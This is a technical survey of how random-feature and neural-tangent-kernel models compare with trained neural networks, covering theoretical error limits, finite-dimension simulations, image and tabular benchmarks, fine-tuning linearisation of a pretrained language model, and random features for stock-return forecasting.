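In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, used it to compare fixed and learned features directly. Each prompt contains L labelled examples of a single-index target with its own direction w*, followed by a new input whose label the model must predict. The fixed-feature and learned-feature models both have one attention layer without the usual softmax. The layer sums the labels in the prompt, weighting each by a trained measure of similarity between its input and the new one.

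The kernel learner maps every input to a fixed list of polynomials, then applies attention to those. The feature learner applies attention to the raw inputs and passes the output, a single number, through a trained nonlinear function. In effect, it estimates w* from the label-weighted average of the inputs, as the first gradient step does, and then adds the nonlinearity. It also depends on the target having a nonzero linear part.

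With unlimited pretraining on an unlimited variety of tasks, Gu and colleagues proved that the kernel learner needs L to be about dᵏ to recover the degree-k part of the target. The feature learner needs only about d examples for all degrees together. Let cₖ² be the share of the target's variance at degree k. At L = αd with noiseless labels, the feature learner's error for large d is

1 − Σₖ cₖ²rᵏ, where r = c₁²/(c₁² + 1/α).

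The test case is a target with 75% of its variance at degree 1 and 25% at degree 2. At L = 10d, r is 0.88 and the feature learner's error is 0.14. The kernel learner's error is 0.34, of which 0.25 comes from the quadratic part, which it does not learn until L is of order d².

The kernel learner does better in some circumstances, such as when there are few pretraining tasks but a great deal of pretraining. Gu and colleagues trained both models on 24 tasks in 32 dimensions, with 1,024 examples per prompt, and gave the kernel learner all polynomials of degree 1 and 2, which are enough to represent the target exactly.

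| Pretraining prompts | Tasks tested | Kernel learner | Feature learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | seen in pretraining | 0.088 | 0.061 |
| 36,864 | new | 0.675 | 0.421 |
| 1.2 million | seen in pretraining | 0.037 | 0.046 |
| 1.2 million | new | 0.657 | 0.354 |

The kernel learner's attention layer has 559² = 312,481 trainable entries, while the feature learner's has 32² = 1,024. Given enough prompts, the larger layer fits the 24 training directions more closely, but this doesn't help with a new direction. Its advantage on the training tasks disappears when the number of tasks increases.

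The kernel learner can also have an advantage at some prompt lengths. The feature learner's nonlinear function is suited to the amount of noise in a direction estimated from L examples, where L is the prompt length in pretraining. If test prompts are much longer or shorter, the function no longer fits, and additional examples can increase the error. The kernel learner always benefits from a longer test prompt. Its predictions can also fluctuate less than the feature learner's when prompts are long in both pretraining and testing and the fixed polynomials include the whole target.

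## Simulations: how well the limits describe finite dimensions

Most of the theorems so far describe the limit as d grows without bound, but the main simulations of these models use between 20 and 500 dimensions. The papers present the results in plots without tables, so the error values below come from the formulas in the earlier sections, except where a paper gives a value.

### Quadratic and cubic targets in 20 to 100 dimensions

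In their paper on linearised networks, Ghorbani and colleagues gave each model a target of degree just above what it should be able to learn. The quadratic target is the sum of xᵢ² over the first half of the coordinates minus the same sum over the second half. The cubic target is the sum of xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ over all coordinates. Inputs are uniform on the sphere, labels are noiseless, and the activation is max(t − 0.5, 0). They fitted the coefficients by least squares, taking the solution with the smallest norm when several fit equally well. Each plotted error is an average over 10 repetitions, measured on 1,500 fresh inputs and divided by the error of the best constant prediction.

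At d = 20, 30, 50 and 100, the RF model did not do meaningfully better than a constant predictor on the quadratic target. At d = 30 and 50, the NT model learned the quadratic target, and its error appeared to go to zero as n grew, but it failed to learn the cubic target. The error of both models peaked when n was close to the number of parameters. Ridge regression lowered this peak but did not change the error at large n.

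The last run replaced the random directions with hand-picked ones. Each neuron took a single randomly chosen coordinate as input, with a random scale, and least squares again fitted only the output weights. The error on the cubic target fell well below that of the constant predictor, because the target is a sum of functions of one coordinate each. This result shows that good first-layer weights exist, but not that training would find them.

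An appendix to the paper adds a qualification. At small d the RF error lies slightly below the constant's, an effect that disappears at d of about 100 or more. The finite-size formula of Defilippis and colleagues accounts for it. If N features capture a share s of the quadratic part, the error relative to the constant is (1 − s)/(1 − N/n) for n > N, so the model beats the constant only when n exceeds N/s. The ridge runs used N = 8d, which gives roughly these values:

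| d | Quadratic coefficients | Neurons N | Share captured | Error with unlimited data | Samples needed to beat a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 209 | 160 | 48% | 0.52 | 330 |
| 30 | 464 | 240 | 35% | 0.65 | 700 |
| 50 | 1,274 | 400 | 22% | 0.78 | 1,800 |
| 100 | 5,049 | 800 | 11% | 0.89 | 7,000 |

The limiting error is 1 in every row. This limit describes the model poorly at d = 30. Even at d = 100, the model captures a tenth of the target, although an experiment with fewer than 7,000 samples would not reveal this.

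The NT model's failure on the cubic target is harder to explain by counting parameters. At d = 30 and N = 240 it has 7,200 parameters, more than the 4,930 cubic coefficients. However, only about 5% of its kernel's weight lies at degree 3, and 24% lies at higher degrees. If one treats the NT features as independent, which no theorem justifies, the same formula suggests that the model captures about a fifth of the cubic part and needs more than 30,000 samples to predict better than a constant.

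### Trained networks in 450 dimensions

In their paper on lazy training, Ghorbani and colleagues compared RF, NT and fully trained networks on a quadratic target with d = 450 and N from 45 to 4,500. Because the theory assumes unlimited data, they used large samples. They trained each NT model and each full network for 200,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent with 100 examples per step, and kept the step size that gave the best fit. They fitted the RF models directly to 500,000 examples, enough to keep the error added by estimating 4,500 coefficients below 1%.

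At the smallest width, 45 neurons, the limiting errors are 0.95 of the target's variance for RF, 0.86 for NT and 0.40 for the trained network, and the simulations matched them closely. So the gap between the trained network and the two fixed-feature models is largest when there are far fewer neurons than input coordinates, where the error depends on which directions the neurons represent.

The finite-d correction is small here. With 4,500 neurons, the limiting RF error is 0.55. The RF model can also represent 4,500 of the roughly 101,000 independent quadratic functions, which the limit leaves out. Including them lowers the error to about 0.52.

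A companion experiment used the classification problem with two Gaussian clouds, where the formulas give training a much smaller advantage. At N = 4,500, the RF limit is 0.49, against 0.45 for both the NT model and the best network. The difference between the two covariances was close to a multiple of the identity matrix, the only kind of quadratic function that random directions capture with few features.

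### Error curves at n = 3d

The proportional regime should match simulations better, because its formulas keep the ratios n/d and N/d finite. In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari tested these formulas with a noiseless linear target, ReLU features and n = 3d. They ran 20 repetitions for each of several values of d. For λ → 0, the theory predicts the following errors, as shares of the target's variance.

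| N/d | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 15 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.68 | infinite | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The simulated errors closely followed the predicted curve, both with a negligible penalty of λ = 10⁻⁸ and with λ = 10⁻³, which lowers the peak. According to *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024), asymptotic formulas of this type are often good approximations at finite sample and feature counts.

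A further experiment tested whether the nonlinear part of a target really acts like label noise. It used d = 100, n = 300 and three targets:

- x₁, with label noise of variance 0.5
- x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2, without noise
- x₁ + x₁x₂/√2, without noise

In each case the linear part has mean square 1, and the nonlinear part and the noise together have mean square 0.5. Mei and Montanari report that the three test errors were very close. For the noisy target, this holds only if the error includes the noise in the new label; without it, the error would be 0.5 lower. The last two targets are a demanding test, because x₁² − 1 and x₁x₂ are about as far from the theorem's random nonlinear part as a quadratic function can be.

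The match cannot be exact at this size. For a very wide model, the limit is 0.69 in all three cases. The finite-size formula gives 0.71 for the noisy target and 0.66 for the other two, because kernel regression can learn a little about quadratic functions from 300 samples but nothing about noise.

### A map of the NT model in 20 dimensions

No exact formula covers the NT model at finite width, so here simulation has to do more of the work. Montanari and Zhong varied both n and the number of parameters Nd at d = 20. The target was a single-index polynomial,

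f*(x) = √0.4·h₁(u) + √0.4·h₂(u) + √0.2·h₄(u), with u = ⟨w*, x⟩,

where hₖ is the Hermite polynomial Heₖ divided by √k!. The labels had noise of variance 0.25. The model used plain ReLUs and the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data.

The training error dropped sharply to zero once Nd passed n, and the test error peaked along the line Nd = n. At n = 46, 444 and 4,304, widening the network lowered the test error to a constant level that matched a direct computation with the infinite-width kernel. At n ≈ d² = 400, the error stayed clearly above zero even in the widest models, and the paper attributes this to the degree-4 part of the target.

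That explanation is right, but 20 dimensions is few enough to change the target itself. A coordinate of a point on this sphere takes extreme values less often than a Gaussian variable does, and the Hermite polynomials are no longer quite orthogonal. An exact split by degree gives these mean squares:

| Part of the target | Large d | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Quadratic | 0.40 | 0.22 |
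| Degree 4 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The floor for n between d² and d³ is therefore 0.09, rather than the large-d value of 0.20. With the noise included, the finite-size formula puts the infinite-width test error at roughly 0.49, 0.25 and 0.10 for the three sample sizes. The last value is about half the large-d floor, but this does not mean that the kernel has learned half of the degree-4 part.

The same paper's experiments at d = 500 show that the theorem's error bound can also be too loose. For a noisy linear target with 4,000 samples and 800 neurons, the error terms add up to about 0.34, even without their logarithmic factors, while the predicted test error is only 0.04, so the theorem guarantees very little. Yet NT regression still closely matched linear ridge regression when n varied from 100 to 4,000, for several penalties. A two-layer network trained from a suitable initialisation also had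 nearly the same test error.

### Why the steps look like slopes

Montanari illustrates the staircase with a sketch in which the error falls at whole values of log n / log d. An actual error curve at d = 100 looks quite different. The table shows results for the infinite-width RF kernel on the running example, a noiseless ReLU neuron, with λ → 0.

| Samples n | log n / log d | Test error, share of variance |
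|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.35 | 30.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 25.6% |
| 2,000 | 1.65 | 20.4% |
| 5,000 | 1.85 | 11.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 6.1% |
| 20,000 | 2.15 | 4.4% |

In the high-dimensional limit, the error would stay at 26.7% until the exponent of d in the sample size reached 2, then drop to 3.3%. In the simulation, the error is already halfway between these values at about 3,500 samples, a third of d².

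Part of the shift comes from the factor 1/k! in the number of coefficients. At d = 100 there are 5,049 quadratic coefficients rather than d² = 10,000. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* accordingly places the possible error peaks at n = d^ℓ/ℓ!. The discrepancy grows with the degree.

The slope also arises because a kernel learns each degree gradually as the sample size grows. For the ReLU kernel, learning 90% of the quadratic part takes about 19 times as many samples as learning 10%, however large d is. The step looks narrower at large d only because the horizontal axis divides log n by log d. On that axis, its width is 0.64 at d = 100 and 0.42 at d = 1,000, and it would shrink to 0.1 at about five trillion dimensions.

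The exponents therefore indicate which parts of a target are learned first, but they predict the error for a given dataset poorly. Defilippis and colleagues make a similar point when they call the relative scaling of n, N and d fundamentally artificial.

### Repeating the RF test on a laptop

The RF experiment needs only a random number generator and a least-squares solver. With d = 100, N = 800 and n = 8,000, the feature matrix takes up about 50 megabytes.

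1. Draw n vectors with independent Gaussian entries and rescale each to length √d. These are the inputs.
2. Draw N more Gaussian vectors and rescale each to length 1. These are the weights, which stay fixed.
3. Label each input with the sum of squares of its first 50 coordinates minus that of the other 50.
4. Compute the n × N matrix of features max(⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − 0.5, 0) and fit the labels by least squares.
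5. Measure the mean squared error on a few thousand fresh inputs, and divide it by the mean square of their labels.
6. Repeat with ten new draws and average.

The error should be close to 0.99, barely better than predicting a constant. Two controls guard against programming mistakes. With the label x₁ instead of the quadratic, the error should be about 0.10. With the quadratic label, but with each weight vector equal to a coordinate vector times a Gaussian random number, the error should fall far below 1.

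The model should succeed when d = 30, N = 2,000 and n = 20,000, with the coordinates split 15 and 15. The network then has over four times as many neurons as there are quadratic coefficients, and the error should drop to roughly 0.06.

### What synthetic inputs leave open

These simulations draw their inputs from the distributions that the theorems assume, so close agreement with the limits shows only that the corrections at finite d are small or predictable. It can't show that photographs or sentences behave like points on a sphere, and the theory for structured inputs suggests that they often don't.

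The results also depend on the target. The quadratic target in the RF test has no linear part, so a model that learns only linear functions explains none of its variance, though the same model would explain most of the variance of a single ReLU neuron.

Higher steps are also hard to simulate. Reaching the cubic step at d = 100 takes on the order of 171,600 samples, and the kernel matrix for that many samples fills about 236 gigabytes in double precision. Experiments on degree 3 and above therefore tend to use a small d, where the distinction between degrees is least sharp.

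## Measurements on real data: networks against their own kernels

Researchers do not know the target function for photographs, sentences or stock returns, so they cannot compute its unlearned part. Instead, they train a network, fit the corresponding RF, NT or kernel model to the same examples, and compare test accuracies. The result depends on the architecture, the number of examples and, to a surprising degree, how they train the network.

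### Noise in the frequencies that matter least

In "When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?", Ghorbani and colleagues tested effective dimension on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of clothing in ten classes, each with 784 grey pixels. They compared a two-layer network of 4,096 neurons, scaled so that its neurons could move during training, with an NT model of the same width, an RF model with 321,126 neurons (to match the number of parameters), the two infinite-width kernels, and polynomial fits of degree 1 and 2. On the original images, all the models except the linear fit reached similar accuracy.

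That alone suggests the images are far from isotropic. With 60,000 samples, or about 784^1.65, a kernel on isotropic inputs would learn only the linear part of the target and should do about as well as the linear fit. A kernel can learn quadratic functions from 60,000 samples only if the effective dimension is well below √60,000, or about 245.

Ghorbani and colleagues then made the training and test images more isotropic. They rewrote each image as a sum of 784 cosine patterns, left the smoothest ones unchanged, added Gaussian noise to the other 600 or so, and converted the result back to pixels. The unchanged patterns account for more than 95% of the variation in the original images, so a method that ignored the noisy ones would lose little information. The parameter τ sets the length of the noise vector relative to the image.

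As τ grew, the accuracy of the RF and NT models and of both kernels fell quickly. The network also lost accuracy but stayed well ahead. A second run used 10,000 training and 2,000 test images of airplanes and cats from CIFAR-10, converted to greyscale. Without noise, the network led the NT kernel by 0.6 percentage points, or 12 test images, which could be due to chance. At τ = 3, the lead was 4.5 points, or 90 images. At that noise level, the squared length of the noise is nine times that of the image, so the total variance is about ten times the original. The variance along the strongest direction hardly changes, so the ratio of total variance to variance in that direction, which is one definition of effective dimension, also rises about tenfold.

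In a further experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues changed which directions carry information about the label while leaving the variances nearly unchanged. They replaced the lowest frequencies of each image with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance, so a classifier had to rely on the lower-variance directions. They tested fully connected networks with two and three layers on Fashion-MNIST, and a small convolutional network, Myrtle-5, on CIFAR-10. Each network and its kernel started with comparable accuracy, but the kernel's accuracy fell much faster as more frequencies were replaced.

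The theory of structured inputs predicts both outcomes. They are evidence about relative sensitivity, since the networks got worse too. The experimenters also chose every ridge penalty by its test performance. This matters little for a gap of 4.5 points, but it makes the 0.6-point difference even less meaningful.

### Convolutional networks and their exact kernels

Until 2019, researchers had to approximate the tangent kernels of convolutional networks that use pooling, because exact computation seemed to need too much computing time. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) published an efficient exact algorithm in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* and ran it on all of CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Their networks had 1,024 channels per layer. Networks and kernels both used squared loss, without data augmentation, batch normalisation,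 dropout or weight decay. Before the output layer, each network either flattened its final image into one long vector or averaged it over all positions (global average pooling).

| Layers | Network, flattened | Kernel, flattened | Network, pooled | Kernel, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
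| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The best kernel reached 77.4% accuracy, about ten points above the previous record for a fixed kernel on this dataset. The best network scored six points higher. Pooling improved kernels and networks by a similar amount, as expected if its main effect is to remove functions that change when the image shifts.

The shallow networks were less accurate than their kernels, partly because of optimisation. The three-layer flattened network failed to fit its training set within 3,000 epochs (passes through the data), whereas kernel regression solves for the best fit directly. Networks and kernels differ more clearly in how much they gain from depth. Between 3 and 21 layers, the flattened network's accuracy rose by almost 16 points, while its kernel's stayed between 64% and 66%.

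Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits. But they also picked the best of three learning rates for each network, the largest 100 times the smallest, and a network is equivalent to its kernel only when the steps are small. Width was therefore not the only difference between the networks and their kernels.

They also fitted a finite-width version of the kernel, an NT model with all layers included, using the gradients of randomly initialised networks with 128 channels as features. In classifying airplanes versus cars, the 11-layer version with pooling reached 56.6% accuracy, little better than guessing, while the exact kernel reached 95.4%. Without pooling, the figures were 87.8% and 93.1%. A poor result for an NT model on real data may therefore come from too few random features rather than a limit of the kernel.

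### How training choices change the ranking

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) changed the training procedure one element at a time. Most runs used CIFAR-10, with three-layer fully connected networks of 2,048 neurons per layer and eight-layer convolutional networks of 512 channels. They repeated several key comparisons on CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST. They trained every baseline network with a small constant learning rate and no regularisation, conditions under which theory predicts kernel behaviour.

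In this baseline, the kernels outperformed the fully connected and flattened convolutional networks but did worse than the convolutional networks with pooling. Later results differed by architecture.

The fully connected network did not outperform its kernel with a larger learning rate, weight decay or early stopping. It matched the kernel only when Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts. Averaging removes the error that comes from random initialisation, so the kernel did better here mostly because it had lower variance.

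Weight decay combined with early stopping added 10 to 15 points to the flattened convolutional network's performance and put it ahead of the kernels. The same architecture can therefore rank above or below the kernels on the same data, depending on how it is trained.

With pooling, a larger learning rate raised the network's accuracy by one or two points, and an average of several networks did much better than the best kernel. But for single networks, the gap between network and kernel shrank to one or two points after regularised ZCA whitening, a preprocessing step that makes the variances of the data more equal across directions while limiting how much it amplifies the weakest ones.

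Whitening improves accuracy even though it makes the inputs more isotropic, as noise does, so it is hard to attribute the results of the noise experiments to isotropy alone. A plausible explanation is that the highest-variance directions in natural photographs are broad variations in brightness and colour, which reveal little about the object. Whitening reduces their variance, so the kernel learns more informative directions earlier. Noise raises the variance of directions without adding any information to them. If so, the effective dimension alone is a poor predictor of accuracy, and one also has to know where the target lies among the kernel's eigenfunctions.

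Lee and colleagues also compared the NTK, which corresponds to linearised training of all layers, with the NNGP kernel, which corresponds to training only the last layer. The NNGP kernel is the deep counterpart of the RF kernel. It usually performed better than the NTK once they had tuned the ridge penalty separately for each, and it needs about half the memory and computation.

One failure in their study came from slow training rather than an error floor. They took a finite network with pooling, linearised it around its initial weights, and trained it for more than 10 million steps. Training accuracy stayed below 90% and test accuracy near 70%, worse than both the original network and the infinite-width kernel. Pooling multiplies the ratio between the kernel's largest and smallest eigenvalues by the number of pixels, here 1,024, and gradient descent fits the components with small eigenvalues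 extremely slowly.

### Small datasets

Kernels do best when data are scarce. Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues tested this in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019), using 90 classification problems from the UCI repository, a standard collection of mostly small tabular datasets. They trained support vector machines with the NTKs of fully connected networks with one to five layers.

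| Method | Average accuracy | Share of datasets with at least 95% of the best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NTK | 81.95% | 72.2% |
| Random forest | 81.56% | 67.8% |
| Gaussian kernel | 81.03% | 72.2% |
| Network, NTK initialisation | 81.02% | 60.0% |
| Network, standard initialisation | 80.88% | 65.6% |
| Polynomial kernel | 78.21% | 62.2% |

The averages are close, but the individual results are more informative. The network and the NTK were within five points of each other on every dataset, while random forests (averages of many decision trees) sometimes differed from both by as much as 20 points. For problems of this size, then, the kernel describes the network's behavior well, and its results vary less from run to run.

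In *Random Features for the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021), the exact NTK again ranked first on 90 small UCI datasets, and a random-feature approximation of it ranked second, ahead of random Fourier features. In *Weighted Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021), the NTK of a five-layer network also clearly beat trained five-layer networks with 1,024 neurons per layer on ten UCI datasets, and reweighting the kernel added another two to three points.

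Experiments on images show how the comparison changes with sample size. Arora and colleagues drew small random samples from CIFAR-10 and compared a 14-layer convolutional NTK with ResNet-34, a widely used deep network with shortcut connections between layers.

| Training images | ResNet-34 | Convolutional NTK | Kernel's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.6% | 15.3% | +0.7 |
| 40 | 19.5% | 21.3% | +1.8 |
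| 160 | 28.3% | 30.5% | +2.2 |
| 320 | 33.2% | 36.6% | +3.4 |
| 640 | 41.7% | 42.6% | +1.0 |
| 1,280 | 49.1% | 48.9% | −0.3 |

From 320 images on, the network improves faster. Each of the last two doublings of the training set added about 8 points to its accuracy and about 6 to the kernel's. If that difference continued, the kernel would fall steadily behind, and in the earlier study the pooled kernels with four or more layers were five to seven points behind their networks at 50,000 images. The two studies are hard to join into one curve, however, because the 14-layer kernel does not derive from ResNet-34, whose architecture may account for some of its faster improvement.

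Computing time also limits kernels to small samples. Lee and colleagues estimate that computing a convolutional kernel with pooling on all of CIFAR-10 takes about 1,200 GPU hours, because it requires comparing every pixel position in every image with every other.

### Why a gap does not identify the unlearned part

The available data are not enough to attribute the six missing points on CIFAR-10 to the high-degree part of the target. Splitting a function by degree requires knowing the function and the distribution of its inputs, and both are unknown for photographs. There are also too few images to estimate the parts by regression. A quadratic function of CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values has about 4.7 million coefficients, but there are only 50,000 training images. For Fashion-MNIST, a quadratic has about 308,000 coefficients, and there are 60,000 training images.

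Real data may not show the steps of the staircase either. Lee and colleagues found that the small eigenvalues of their kernels on CIFAR-10 fall off as a power law, which favours a smooth decline in the error. A smooth error curve is therefore not evidence against the theory, but it has no obvious point where the kernel has finished learning one degree and not yet begun the next.

Accuracy is also hard to relate to the theorems, which concern squared error. In the rules-and-facts model, a classifier could be accurate while missing more than a third of the target's mean square. A kernel could therefore match its network's accuracy on the unperturbed images and still leave a substantial part of the target unlearned. A gap in accuracy may have causes other than an unlearned part, such as a badly conditioned fit or a higher learning rate.

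The noise experiments come closest to testing the mechanism because they change a quantity in the theory while keeping the methods fixed. However, they still define the hard-to-learn information by spatial frequency, a property of directions in the input space. Spatial frequency does not determine the target's degree, since a target can be linear in the high-frequency components or have high degree in the low-frequency ones.

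### Fine-tuning pretrained language models

Most practical training now starts from a pretrained model. If fine-tuning then moves the weights only slightly, the model behaves like its first-order expansion around the pretrained weights. This is still a kernel regime, but the fixed features come from pretraining instead of random initialization.

According to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026), Sadhika Malladi and colleagues had proved that fine-tuning with a suitable prompt can follow kernel dynamics under certain conditions, but their measurements showed that it does not always do so. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues directly measured how far fine-tuning departs from kernel dynamics. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains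 a small low-rank correction to each. A penalty of strength λ pulled the weights back towards their starting values. In the kernel regime, training with this penalty amounts to ridge regression, whereas training with ordinary weight decay towards zero does not.

The two tasks below are CoLA, classifying sentences as grammatical or not, and SST-2, classifying film reviews as positive or not. The output gap is the distance between the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of its linearised version.

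| λ | CoLA: weight change | CoLA: output gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: weight change | SST-2: output gap | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

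A stronger penalty always kept the weights closer to their starting point, and accuracy barely fell up to λ = 10. The output gap did not shrink as consistently as the paper describes. On SST-2, a weak penalty widened the gap, which fell below its unpenalised value only from λ = 5 and was still more than 80% of that value at λ = 10. These figures suggest that a penalty can push fine-tuning towards the kernel regime with little loss of accuracy, but they do not show that ordinary fine-tuning is already in that regime.

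Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also asked whether the tangent kernel can predict the success of fine-tuning before it starts. They computed the kernel on 32 random training examples and took its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to each. Across four tasks, with the same layers fine-tuned each time, accuracy was higher where the condition number was lower. Within one task, the condition number was much less useful. On IMDb film reviews, it ranged from about 10 to 5,900 depending on which weights they trained, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. They attribute this mismatch to the added constant, which they kept the same even though the number and type of trained weights changed.

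RoBERTa-base is tiny by 2026 standards, and there is little evidence for larger models. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) checks for lazy behaviour in LLaMA-3-8B, a model 64 times as large, to support a theory about the output layer's tangent kernel. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends the theory of NTK stability to sufficiently wide pretrained transformer decoders, but how wide models in actual use need to be is an empirical question.

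Even if fine-tuning turns out to be lazy in many cases, the error floors for random features would not carry over, because they depend on a kernel that treats all input directions alike. The tangent kernel of a pretrained network comes from features that earlier training has adapted to language, and a function of high degree in the raw input may be nearly linear in those features. Arora and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on images in their small-data study. They took features from a network pretrained on ImageNet and replaced the usual linear classifier on top with a convolutional NTK, which improved accuracy on VOC07 when there were few labelled examples.

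### Random features as a forecasting method

In finance, random features are sometimes used as the forecasting method itself rather than as a stand-in for a network. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, used random Fourier features to predict the monthly return of the US stock market from 14 economic indicators and the previous month's return. Each forecast used 600 random features and the last ten years of data (120 observations). He averaged 500 forecasts with different random draws, which removes most of the randomness of the features, much as averaging networks does.

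Returns are hard to predict because they are so noisy. Laguerre estimated the ratio of signal to noise at 0.68%, so even a perfect forecast would explain less than 1% of the variance of returns. As a rough guide, under the rule for a linear signal with isotropic inputs, the best ratio of total penalty to linear weight would be about 147, whereas the ReLU RF kernel supplies only 0.36 by itself. Fitting the training data exactly, as some earlier work on return prediction had recommended, is then a bad idea.

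Laguerre's theory compares random-feature ridge regression with always forecasting zero. For a given penalty, he derived the signal-to-noise ratio above which the regression does better. If the target's signal is spread evenly over all the kernel's eigenfunctions, the regression never does better, whatever the penalty. He estimated that the signal in the stock data is mildly concentrated on the leading eigenfunctions, which is enough for a useful forecast in principle.

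The relation between indicators and returns can also weaken after the training period, and then the penalty λ has to be larger. The smallest safe λ was about 0.0013 with a stable relation, 0.0019 to guard against losing 75% of the signal, and 0.14 to guard against losing 99.99%.

He then ran a backtest from 1990 to 2020 that divided money between the stock market and Treasury bills according to the forecast. He measured performance as the risk-free return an investor would accept in place of the strategy. For an investor with low risk aversion who could neither borrow nor sell short, that return was 7.95% a year with random features and 2.63% with the zero forecast.

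The benchmark is weak because an investor who expects stocks to return zero, and can't sell them short, puts everything into Treasury bills. This is also why the 2.63% hardly changes with risk aversion. Much of the difference may therefore reflect the ordinary reward for owning stocks over three decades. A portfolio that always held the market would be a more demanding comparison. Testing whether fixed features left any predictable part of the returns unlearned would require training a network on the same 120 observations.
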